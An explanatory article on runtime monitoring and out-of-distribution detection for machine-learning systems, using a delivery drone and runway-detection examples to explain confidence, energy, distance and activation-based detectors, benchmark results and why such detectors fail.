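# How AI systems check whether their actions are reasonable and safe in novel situations

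## What does it mean for an AI system to check its own actions?

Runtime monitoring means watching an AI system while it works to catch problems that testing missed. A component called a monitor tracks the system's inputs, internal workings or outputs, and raises an alarm or blocks an action when something looks wrong. Engineers attach monitors to vision systems for landing aircraft, household robots, cars, and software agents that write and run code. In all of these systems, the hard cases are the ones that neither the designers nor the training data covered.

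Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) point out in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* that a robot in the open world can meet an unlimited variety of situations, so no amount of testing can rule out rare failures. Designers can hard-code a defence against a known danger, such as a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but this works only when the dangers are few and someone has thought of them all.

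The helicopter example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, an early statement of the problem. The paper also describes a speech recogniser that was trained on clean recordings, does badly on noisy ones and often reports high confidence in its mistakes. In another example, an office cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet tries to wash one with soap. The paper's goal is for a system under new conditions to often perform well and to detect when it is performing badly. Amodei and colleagues also warn that a safety check that is itself a trained model can fail without any warning when new data differ enough from its training data. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) has since matched particular causes of changed data with particular safety problems.

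### Unfamiliar, mistaken or unacceptable

When an AI system checks an action, it may be checking whether the situation is unfamiliar, whether a component is about to be wrong, or whether the intended action is acceptable. These checks can give very different results, as a hypothetical delivery drone shows.

Suppose a drone flies over a park where a twelve-metre inflatable octopus is spread out on the grass. The drone's training images contain nothing like it. But the octopus is far below the flight path, the position estimate is accurate, and the obstacle detector correctly finds nothing ahead, so the drone can keep flying even though the scene is unfamiliar.

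On Tuesday, low sun reflects off a glass tower into the drone's camera and shifts its position estimate several metres to one side. The scene is familiar, since the training set contains many sunlit glass towers, but one component is producing a wrong output. Delivering the parcel is still a good plan, but the drone would now deliver it to the wrong place.

Suppose a drone locates its landing pad with high confidence and to the centimetre, but the roof around the pad is on fire. The drone must not land, even though its pad detector has made no error. Landing would be unsafe whether or not the scene counts as unfamiliar, which depends on how much smoke the training images contained.

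A large part of the research measures unfamiliarity and hopes that it will stand in for error. The hope has some basis, since neural networks usually do well on data like their training data and worse on data further away. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that the substitution misleads in both directions. They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct:

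D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the true answer for input x. The scope is specific to one network, and another network trained for the same task would probably have a different scope. The in-distribution set, meaning the inputs drawn from the same source as the training data, does not depend on the network. A detector that rejects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those from a different source, therefore rejects the model's correct answers on OOD inputs and accepts its wrong answers on in-distribution ones.

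There is also no sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues brightened images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, in steps, and one classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. Nothing in the data determines at which step the images became out-of-distribution. It is much easier to tell whether the classifier was wrong about a given image, because its answer can be compared with the image's label.

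Neither measurement can show that descending onto a burning roof is unacceptable. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, explains that a command's physical consequences depend on the state in which it is carried out, so the command alone is not enough to judge whether it is admissible. "Descend four metres" is acceptable above a clear roof but not above a burning one. Reliable control does not help, because a stable controller will still carry out an unsafe objective. Judging whether an action is acceptable takes knowledge of fire, parcels and what people would mind, which a statistic of the camera image does not supply.

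### What counts as unfamiliar

Before training a system, engineers can define its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. For the drone, these might be daylight, a mapped city and wind below ten metres per second. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) defined a domain for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Its requirements include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, set ranges for the angles of approach, clear daylight and a fully visible runway. Training data should match the domain but often do not. When the researchers compared a public dataset for this task with the permitted positions and angles, only about 64% of its 12,212 training images fell within them.

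A model can fail on inputs from within the domain it was designed for. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) illustrate this with traffic signs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain and a rare European sign is inside it, but the rare sign may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn some other sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

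Researchers sort unfamiliar inputs by what has changed. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct labels stay the same. Formally, p(x), the distribution of inputs x, changes, while p(y|x), the distribution of correct labels y for a given input, does not. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime pictures. Trees look different in the dark, but "tree" is still the correct label. In a semantic shift, things appear for which the system has no correct label. For example, if the drone meets a tethered balloon and its list of labels covers only birds, aircraft and cables, any label it chooses will be wrong.

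The distinction affects whether to clean up the input, discard it or retrain the model, though *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that the right response varies even among shifts of a single type. The distinction is also less clear than the notation suggests. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) imagine a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles, which may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat could then count as either a new class or an unusual member of an old one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds that the assumption that p(y|x) has stayed fixed can't be tested, because a deployed system receives few or no correct labels.

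Elhafsi and colleagues use "semantic anomaly" to mean an unusual combination of individually familiar things that misleads the system. Tesla's driver-assistance system has disengaged because of switched-off traffic lights carried on a truck, and its cars have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The traffic lights were real and the stop signs were recognisable, so it is hard to blame the detector. Even a detector with perfect estimates of its own uncertainty need not have treated them as out-of-distribution. For the drone, the equivalent would be a landing-pad symbol printed on the tarpaulin of a moving lorry. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the term for a member of a new class, described above as a semantic shift.

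Problems can arise from a single input, but also from gradual drift in the data. Sinha and colleagues mention actuators that wear out slowly until a learned model of the drone's motion becomes dangerously inaccurate, though any one sensor reading might look normal. Detecting drift requires statistics over many inputs, such as the share of unfamiliar ones in a consecutive stretch, and Guérin and colleagues treat it as a separate problem from judging one input. Tracking accuracy directly would be better. However, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, that the correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so engineers track changes in the data as a proxy.

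### From observation to intervention

Monitoring has four steps: observe, score, decide and intervene. The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues includes a simple example. The monitor observes the camera image and scores it by computing its brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and quantity of edges. To decide, it compares each number with the range found in the training images, excluding an extreme slice such as 1%, and raises an alarm if any number falls outside its range. It then intervenes by rejecting the image before the runway detector processes it. The threshold is the value at which a score triggers an alarm. On the drone, it might be a wind reading of ten metres per second.

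Designers can choose what the system monitors and how it intervenes. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. An image can look normal and produce a confident output even when the internal features that should support that output are missing. Interventions range from asking the operator a question to changing behaviour completely. Stopping can be unsafe for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

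The monitor may sit inside the acting model and use that model's own features, as when the drone relies on its pad detector's confidence. Hodge and colleagues call this a filter. It takes little computation because only one algorithm runs, but its quality depends on the quality of the model it is meant to check. A wrapper is a second algorithm placed around the model, such as a program that compares the camera's position estimate with satellite positioning. Its checks are more independent, and its builders can design it to target inputs that cause the model to make mistakes, though they often have to tailor it to one model.

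A system can combine several monitors. Dario and colleagues use three in sequence: a rule-based check of the aircraft's position and attitude, a check of the image statistics, and, after the network has run, a check of its internal values. Engineers can verify and certify rules of this kind, but the rules miss problems that affect only the image. When the researchers added fog or blur to the test images, the position data did not change, so the rule-based check had nothing to detect.

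The monitor may also be a person. In the manual monitoring that Naveed and colleagues describe, engineers inspect the system from time to time or wait for users to complain, which works far better for slow drift than for emergencies. Asking a person to approve each risky action is quicker, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that an agent may act too often or too fast for people to judge. The agent would then need to decide for itself which actions to ask about and have something safe to do while it waits, so human approval does not remove the need for automatic checking.

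### False alarms, misses and two common measures

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing needed to change, as when the drone turns back because of the octopus. A miss is a failure to raise an alarm when intervention was needed, as when the drone descends onto the burning roof. What counts as a false alarm or a miss depends on the consequences. Sinha and colleagues observe that failing to detect an unknown species of bird in the distance is less likely to cause a collision than failing to detect a nearby tree. For any given score, a stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

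AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of the two main measures in research on unfamiliar inputs. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. If the drone's detector has an AUROC of 0.9 for night pictures, it ranks the night picture as more unusual in nine out of ten random pairs of a day and a night picture. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) notes that the measure does not depend on any threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but a working drone has to use one particular threshold.

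FPR@95 is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. If the familiar inputs are daytime pictures and the OOD inputs are night pictures, an FPR@95 of 30% means the detector accepts 30 out of 100 night pictures as familiar.

The abbreviation stands for "false positive rate", which is easy to misread. "Positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input classified as familiar, which is closer to a miss than to a false alarm. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines the measure correctly but still links it to false alarms. Guérin and colleagues use "false positive" differently, for a valid input that the monitor rejects.

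A detector with a good AUROC can still have a poor FPR@95. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf et al., 2023) tested detectors on images from classes absent from the training labels. For one large pretrained vision network, the best detector reached an average AUROC of 95.0% but still accepted 27.5% of the unfamiliar images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. That threshold also rejects 5% of familiar images, so a drone that scored ten pictures a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds, on average, during a normal flight. Both metrics measure only how well a detector separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so a detector with perfect scores on both would still flag the octopus and could miss the glare.

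## How do systems detect unfamiliar inputs?

Most detectors of unfamiliar inputs reuse a classifier already trained for another job. The classifier turns an image into features, the numbers computed by its second-to-last layer, and then turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. A detector can use the logits, the features or the activity of individual neurons. It can also compare several classifiers, or use a separate model of what familiar data look like.

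### Confidence and energy

The softmax function converts the logits f_1, f_2 and so on into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The simplest detector takes the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class, called the maximum softmax probability, and flags the input if that probability falls below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this method as a starting point for the field. It relies on the assumption that a network spreads its probability over several classes when an input is unfamiliar.

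Neural networks often fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. The softmax rarely spreads probability evenly across the possible answers, because exponentials magnify small differences between logits. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the classifier gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. That probability was useless as an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. But real digits usually received an even higher probability, so the score still separated digits from noise fairly well, with an AUROC of 90%.

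Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the probability with a quantity called energy:

E(x) = −T log Σ_c exp(f_c / T)

T is a constant that can stay at 1. Lower energy means a more familiar input. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so if every logit rises by ten, the probabilities stay the same, but the energy falls by ten. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs because it raises the logit of the correct class, so the overall size of the logits carries information that the softmax discards.

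With T = 1, the two scores have a simple relation:

log max_c p_c = E(x) + max_c f_c

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high maximum logit, and these partly cancel in softmax confidence. In one pair of images from Liu and colleagues, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number received confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using energy instead of softmax confidence cut the average FPR@95 over six unfamiliar datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. However, softmax confidence had the higher AUROC on house numbers and textures.

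### Distance in feature space

Another approach assumes that unfamiliar inputs produce features far from those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run every training image through the network and compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class. They also compute one covariance matrix V, shared by all classes, which describes how features vary around those means. For a new input with features z, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is:

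d²(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix V⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary. The method assumes that each class's features form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues support this assumption by showing that such clouds would lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The converse does not follow, since a softmax classifier can work well on features that aren't Gaussian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports a statistical test on learned features, which found that they were not normally distributed.

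Lee and colleagues tested the basic distance on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. It detected 54.5% of house-number images as unfamiliar, compared with 32.5% for softmax confidence. Detection rose to 96.4% after they changed each image's pixels slightly in the direction that shortened its distance and combined distances from several layers of the network, using weights fitted on validation samples.

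Sun and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption. They scale every training feature vector to length one and store it. For a new input they scale z in the same way, measure its distance to all the stored vectors and take the k-th smallest:

r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

Here z_(k) is the k-th nearest stored vector. The remaining assumption is that unfamiliar inputs land where training examples are sparse. The scaling is essential because familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors, so the raw distance between two of them can be large. Sun and colleagues found that scaling improved FPR@95 by about 61%.

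### A worked example

Suppose a drone's classifier uses two features to distinguish birds, aircraft and cables. The mean features are (2, 0) for birds, (0, 2) for aircraft and (−2, 0) for cables. Each class spreads by one unit in every direction, so V is the identity matrix and the Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance. For features (z₁, z₂), the logits are 2z₁ for birds, 2z₂ for aircraft and −2z₁ for cables.

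The engineers set an alarm for any confidence below 0.6 and another for any distance above 2.5. More than 90% of familiar pictures pass each test.

The first picture shows a distant gull gliding with stiff wings, and its features are (1, 0.9). The logits are 2, 1.8 and −2, and their exponentials are 7.39, 6.05 and 0.14, which add up to 13.57 before rounding. The confidence is 7.39 / 13.57 = 0.54. The nearest class mean is the bird mean, at a distance of √(1² + 0.9²) = 1.35.

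The second picture shows a tethered balloon, for which the classifier has no label. Its features are (2, −4), so the logits are 4, −8 and −4. The first exponential, 54.60, is much larger than the other two, so the confidence is 0.9997. The nearest mean is again the one for birds, at a distance of 4.

| Picture | Label chosen | Confidence | Confidence alarm (below 0.6) | Distance | Distance alarm (above 2.5) |
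|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | bird | 0.54 | yes | 1.35 | no |
| Balloon | bird | 0.9997 | no | 4.00 | yes |

The confidence score wrongly flags the gull and misses the balloon. The classifier treats a strongly negative z₂ only as evidence against "aircraft", so the balloon's unusual second feature raises the classifier's confidence. Energy also misses the balloon, because the balloon's score of −4.00 is almost the same as an average bird's −4.02. Distance isn't always the better score, though, because it would have been zero if the balloon's features had been (2, 0).

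One remedy is to combine the scores. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised softmax score. For some networks, the sum outperformed either score alone when the unfamiliar images were textures. It had no clear advantage on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, or on ImageNet-OOD, a dataset designed to isolate new classes from other changes.

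### Disagreement and likelihood

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. It can serve as a detector if its members agree where the training data settled the answer and disagree elsewhere. The calculation uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

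H(average of p) = average of H(p) + disagreement

Suppose two networks each give 50% to "bird" and 50% to "aircraft". The averaged prediction and each network's own prediction all have an entropy of one bit, so the disagreement, which is the difference between the two, is zero. If one network is certain of "bird" and the other is certain of "aircraft", the average is the same, but each network's own entropy is zero, so the disagreement is one bit. In the first case, the picture is probably ambiguous. In the second, the training data did not determine the answer, which is a better sign that the input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that disagreement still measures uncertainty about which known label is right, and that it shrinks as familiar data accumulate, whether or not unfamiliar inputs exist.

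A more direct method uses a generative model. Engineers train it on familiar inputs to estimate their probability density p(x), and the monitor raises an alarm when log p(x) is low. This method assumes that the model gives unfamiliar inputs a lower density than familiar ones, but several studies that Li and colleagues cite found the reverse. Li and colleagues also trained generative models of different sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces and tested them on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles. Models that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at detecting the CIFAR-10 pictures.

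### Records of neuron activity

A monitor can also keep a record of how the network's neurons responded to the training data. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) monitor a layer near the output, where a neuron is active if its value is above zero. After training, they run the training images through the network again and record the pattern of active and inactive neurons for each correctly classified image. In operation, the monitor checks whether a new input's pattern matches one recorded for the predicted class.

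An exact match is too strict, so the monitor also accepts patterns that differ from a recorded one in at most γ positions. Cheng and colleagues call the accepted set the comfort zone. If 001 is a recorded pattern and γ is 1, then 101, 011 and 000 also pass.

One test of the monitor used a classifier of handwritten digits that misclassified 1.19% of validation images. With γ = 0, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and the classifier was wrong on 10.7% of those. With γ = 2, it flagged only 0.6%, and the classifier was wrong on 31.7% of those. Each alarm was more likely to indicate a mistake at the higher setting, but the figures imply that the share of all mistakes caught fell from about 69% to about 16%. The images were ordinary digits from the same source as the training data, so the test measured how well the monitor finds errors, not how well it finds unfamiliar inputs.

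*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor that uses the range of each neuron's values, because recording only ones and zeros loses a lot of detail. For each class, the method collects the values produced by correctly classified training images, groups similar ones into clusters, and draws the smallest box around each cluster. In the paper's small example with two neurons, the box for one class runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. The monitor accepts a prediction of that class if the neurons' values are (0.02, 0.35) and rejects it if they are (0.40, 0.48). The rejected values lie inside the other class's box, but the monitor checks only the boxes of the predicted class.

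The method assumes that layers near the output produce similar values for inputs of the same class and different values for inputs of different classes. It never rejects an input used to build the boxes. A value outside every box is certain to be outside the range recorded from the training data, and Cheng and colleagues consider this certainty an advantage of such records when a safety authority has to certify the monitor. However, the monitor can reject an input that the network classifies correctly if there was too little training data, and it can accept an unfamiliar input whose values fall inside a box.

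Engineers can adjust the boxes as they would a threshold. In a test with five known and five unknown digits, Henzinger and colleagues found that enlarging every box by a factor of 0.09 removed all false alarms. In later work, *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several bits per neuron to record which interval a value falls in, and *RangeAD* (2026) cuts off the most extreme training values, such as the outermost 1%, so that a few odd training examples don't stretch the range.

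### Cost and access

Sun and colleagues timed several detection methods on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Softmax confidence and energy each took 7.0 milliseconds per image, nearest-neighbour distance took 10.3, and Mahalanobis distance took 35.8. The nearest-neighbour method also must store 2,048 numbers for each of roughly a million training images. Using a random 1% of those images worked about as well and cut the time to 7.0 milliseconds.

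Checking activation records can also take little computation, depending on how engineers store them. Henzinger and colleagues checked 10,000 digits on a laptop in about two seconds while watching four layers. In the same comparison, Cheng and colleagues' design took 17 seconds for one layer of 40 neurons and ran out of memory on a layer of 84. It stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compressed graph of all the accepted bit strings, which has a practical limit of about 200 neurons. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), later monitors count the bits that differ instead of using the diagram.

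| Score | What the monitor needs | Extra work per input |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Output probabilities | Almost none |
| Energy | Logits | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features, class means, covariance matrix | A distance to each class |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Features, stored training features | A search of the store |
| Ensemble disagreement | Outputs of several networks | A run of each additional network |
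| Generative likelihood | The input and a separate model | A run of that model |
| Activation records | Values inside the network | A comparison with the record |

Limited access to a classifier can rule out some detection methods, however accurate they are. If a supplier's classifier returns only probabilities, its customer can use softmax confidence but cannot compute the energy, because many different sets of logits produce the same probabilities. Feature distances and activation records require access to the network's internals. A generative model works without access to the classifier, but someone has to train it.

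### Training with example outliers

All the scores so far can work without any unfamiliar examples. Engineers who have some can use them to train the classifier itself. In outlier exposure, the network learns to label familiar images correctly and to give every class the same probability on a set of outliers. The loss that training minimises is:

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + α ℓ(f(x′), u)

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, x is a familiar image with label y, x′ is an outlier, u is the even distribution over the classes, and α sets how much the outliers count. Liu and colleagues fine-tune the energy instead, by adding this penalty to the classification loss:

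L_energy = max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))²

The first term penalises familiar images with an energy above m_in, and the second penalises outliers with an energy below m_out. Training therefore creates a gap between the energies of the two groups. After training, the monitor computes the energy as before, so each input needs no extra computation.

On benchmarks, fine-tuning with energy lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR@95 from 33.0% to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure. Liu and colleagues drew their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied web collection, after removing the pictures that also appeared in the familiar data. Few drone operators have a comparable set of outliers for the sky above a city. Setting the margins also requires data. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, sets m_in and m_out from an existing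 model's energies on held-out familiar and unfamiliar images.

The outliers used in training also have to resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will later receive. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an additional "unfamiliar" class. The network classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar because they look like cups, but it failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

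In these tests, outlier exposure also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images with a covariate shift. A drone trained this way might flag more balloons but recognise fewer trees at night.

### What benchmarks show

Near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, are usually harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, which look very different. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the best nearest-neighbour detector for CIFAR-10 accepted an average of 11.1% of unfamiliar images as familiar across five standard datasets of house numbers, textures and scenes. With the same threshold rule, it accepted 38.8% of images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset of small photographs with different classes.

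Results from small photographs have not carried over reliably to larger problems. In the same study, Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR@95 of 37.9% on CIFAR-10 but 87.4% on ImageNet, where its AUROC of 55% was close to guessing. No single score was best on every test, either. On ImageNet, without special training of the features, nearest-neighbour distance wrongly accepted only 10.9% of texture images. It wrongly accepted 78.2% of pictures from a collection of places, while energy accepted 64.9% of them.

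More recently, Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, including modern designs, with softmax confidence, energy and two similar scores based on the logits. The average FPR@95 was above 60%. The 27.5% from *In or Out?*, quoted earlier, is much better, but it comes from one strong network paired with its best detector. An operator cannot pick the best detector this way without knowing what unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

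Detectors can be almost useless on near-OOD inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily. They found a similar problem with a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data, but detectors based on its uncertainty did little better than accepting 95% of all inputs at random. They accepted more than 92% of examples from one unfamiliar dataset and more than 95% from another.

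Far-OOD inputs, which differ greatly from the training data, are easier to detect on average. But every logit-based score that Li and colleagues tried did about as well as chance on "striped" textures, even though textures look little like ImageNet's photographs of objects. Larger networks with more varied training data generally did better, though progress on ImageNet-OOD was slow.

Newer scores have not clearly replaced the oldest one, maximum softmax probability. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) described it as a baseline that was still hard to beat. In 2025, Li and colleagues found it highly competitive even on the more demanding benchmarks, and they attributed the limited performance of all these scores to what they measure.

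## Why do detectors of unfamiliar inputs fail?

Engineers want to know whether an input comes from outside the training distribution, but Li and colleagues argue that most detectors measure something else. A distance score measures how far the input's features lie from the training features, and a confidence score measures how sure the classifier is about which of its known labels to choose. Unfamiliar inputs often have distant features and leave the classifier unsure, but nothing in the training guarantees either.

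### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart. The drone's classifier, which sorts pictures into birds, aircraft and cables, could do this by measuring how wing-like an outline is and how long and thin it is. Measuring whether the surface is stretched fabric wouldn't help, because none of the three classes is made of fabric. A tethered balloon with stubby tail fins could then have the same features as a typical bird, and no score computed from those features would distinguish the two.

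This happened in the small classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks described earlier, whose features for dogs and cats overlapped. Li and colleagues report that the network was 95% accurate on its three classes. But it had not learned what distinguishes a dog from a cat, because that doesn't help distinguish a cat from a truck.

Confidence failed in a similar test. An even smaller network, trained to tell cars from trucks, labelled clear pictures of dogs as trucks. Its confidence in those labels was distributed almost exactly like its confidence when labelling real trucks, so no threshold could reliably separate the dogs from the trucks.

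These networks were trained to distinguish only two or three classes. A network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet has to learn many more features, so there are more ways for a new object to look unusual. Even so, softmax confidence had an average FPR@95 of 66.5% across the 14 ImageNet networks that Li and colleagues tested.

Detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence also flag familiar inputs as unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a keyboard beside a monitor, and a good classifier should be unsure which single label to give them. When all the familiar test images showed several classes, the AUROC for distinguishing them from images of new classes fell to about 0.6. Many of a confidence-based detector's false alarms would therefore come from ordinary scenes that contain several objects.

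Disagreement between networks shrinks as familiar data accumulate, which can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. In one experiment, researchers replaced a network's last layer with a Bayesian one, which keeps a range of plausible weights and is less confident where those weights disagree. As they added familiar examples, the range narrowed and detection worsened until it was close to that of an ordinary network.

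### Missing information and hidden information

A feature-based detector can miss an unfamiliar input because the features contain no sign of it, or because the detector relies on the wrong features. Li and colleagues separated these causes with what they call an oracle. For each of four ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones by their features, then tested it on images not used in training. A real monitor couldn't be built this way, because its builders would need the unfamiliar images in advance, but the oracle's mistakes indicate how much information the features lack.

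On ImageNet-OOD, the dataset of new classes, even the oracle could not separate the groups cleanly. The irreducible error, defined as one minus the oracle's AUROC, was still above 5% for the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle was linear. A curved boundary might separate features that a flat one cannot, so the figure is only an estimate of the limit.

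The other cause is that hundreds of irrelevant directions obscure the information the features contain. The researchers showed this with a second kind of cheating, which used the unfamiliar inputs to choose the directions. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the best AUROC, and computed Mahalanobis distance in only those directions. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

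Which directions were useful also depended on the unfamiliar data. For one transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector much worse at recognising textures or iNaturalist photographs as unfamiliar. Two more elaborate scores, relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using familiar data alone. On the transformers, they performed little or no better than ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

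Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 settings, including documents and text. In one, a language model learned to classify newsgroup posts from training data that excluded the Macintosh hardware group. Detectors fitted only on familiar posts had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60 on the excluded group, while a linear classifier given labelled examples from that group reached 0.88. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so it is only modest evidence, but it suggests that the problem is not limited to photographs.

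### Why a better density model can be a worse detector

A generative model seems to avoid these problems, because it estimates the density of familiar data directly. But density is only half of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are proportional to a ratio:

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

The generative model supplies the denominator but no information about the numerator. Li and colleagues illustrate the consequence with inputs that are single numbers instead of images. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and unfamiliar inputs follow N(2, 1). The engineers model the familiar data as N(μ, 1) and must choose μ. The detector treats inputs with a lower modelled density as more unusual, which here means inputs further from μ.

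The AUROC can be worked out exactly. Let u be a random familiar input and v a random unfamiliar one. The detector ranks them correctly when |v − μ| > |u − μ|, and squaring both sides turns this into:

(v − u)(v + u − 2μ) > 0

The two factors are independent normal variables, each with variance 2. Let a be the probability that the first is positive and b the probability that the second is. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1), then a = Φ(√2) = 0.921 and b = Φ(√2(1 − μ)). The product is positive when both factors are positive or both are negative, so:

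AUROC = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For the true model, μ = 0, b is also 0.921 and the AUROC is 0.855. As μ moves towards minus infinity, b approaches 1 and the AUROC rises to 0.921, although the model fits the familiar data worse and worse.

This happens because the true model counts very low and very high numbers as equally unusual. Suppose a familiar input is −1.5 and an unfamiliar one is 0.5. With μ = 0, the familiar input looks more unusual because it is further from the centre. With μ = −10, their distances from the centre are 8.5 and 10.5, so the detector ranks them correctly. A model centred far to the left in effect ranks inputs from lowest to highest, which is the best possible ranking when all the unfamiliar data lie to the right.

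The engineers would have to know that, however. The last column below shows what happens if the unfamiliar data follow N(−2, 1) instead.

| Model's centre μ | Loss of fit (μ²/2) | AUROC, unfamiliar data at 2 | AUROC, unfamiliar data at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −3 | 4.5 | 0.921 | 0.081 |

The loss of fit is the drop in average log-likelihood on familiar data. The true model does equally well on both sides, so it is a sensible choice for someone who knows nothing about the unfamiliar data. The example shows that improving the fit does not necessarily improve detection, because the best score depends on where the unfamiliar inputs are. It does not show that bad density models make good detectors.

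The same thing happened with a real network's features. Mahalanobis distance amounts to a density model that places a Gaussian cloud around each class. Li and colleagues gradually changed the clouds from their measured shape to a sphere. With each step, the model fitted ImageNet's features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

Density also depends on details that nobody meant to monitor. The researchers imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of the individual breeds would rate an ordinary dog as much more unusual than an ordinary cat. A monitor meant to catch other kinds of animal should model only "dog" and "cat". Someone has to choose that level of detail, because the data do not determine it.

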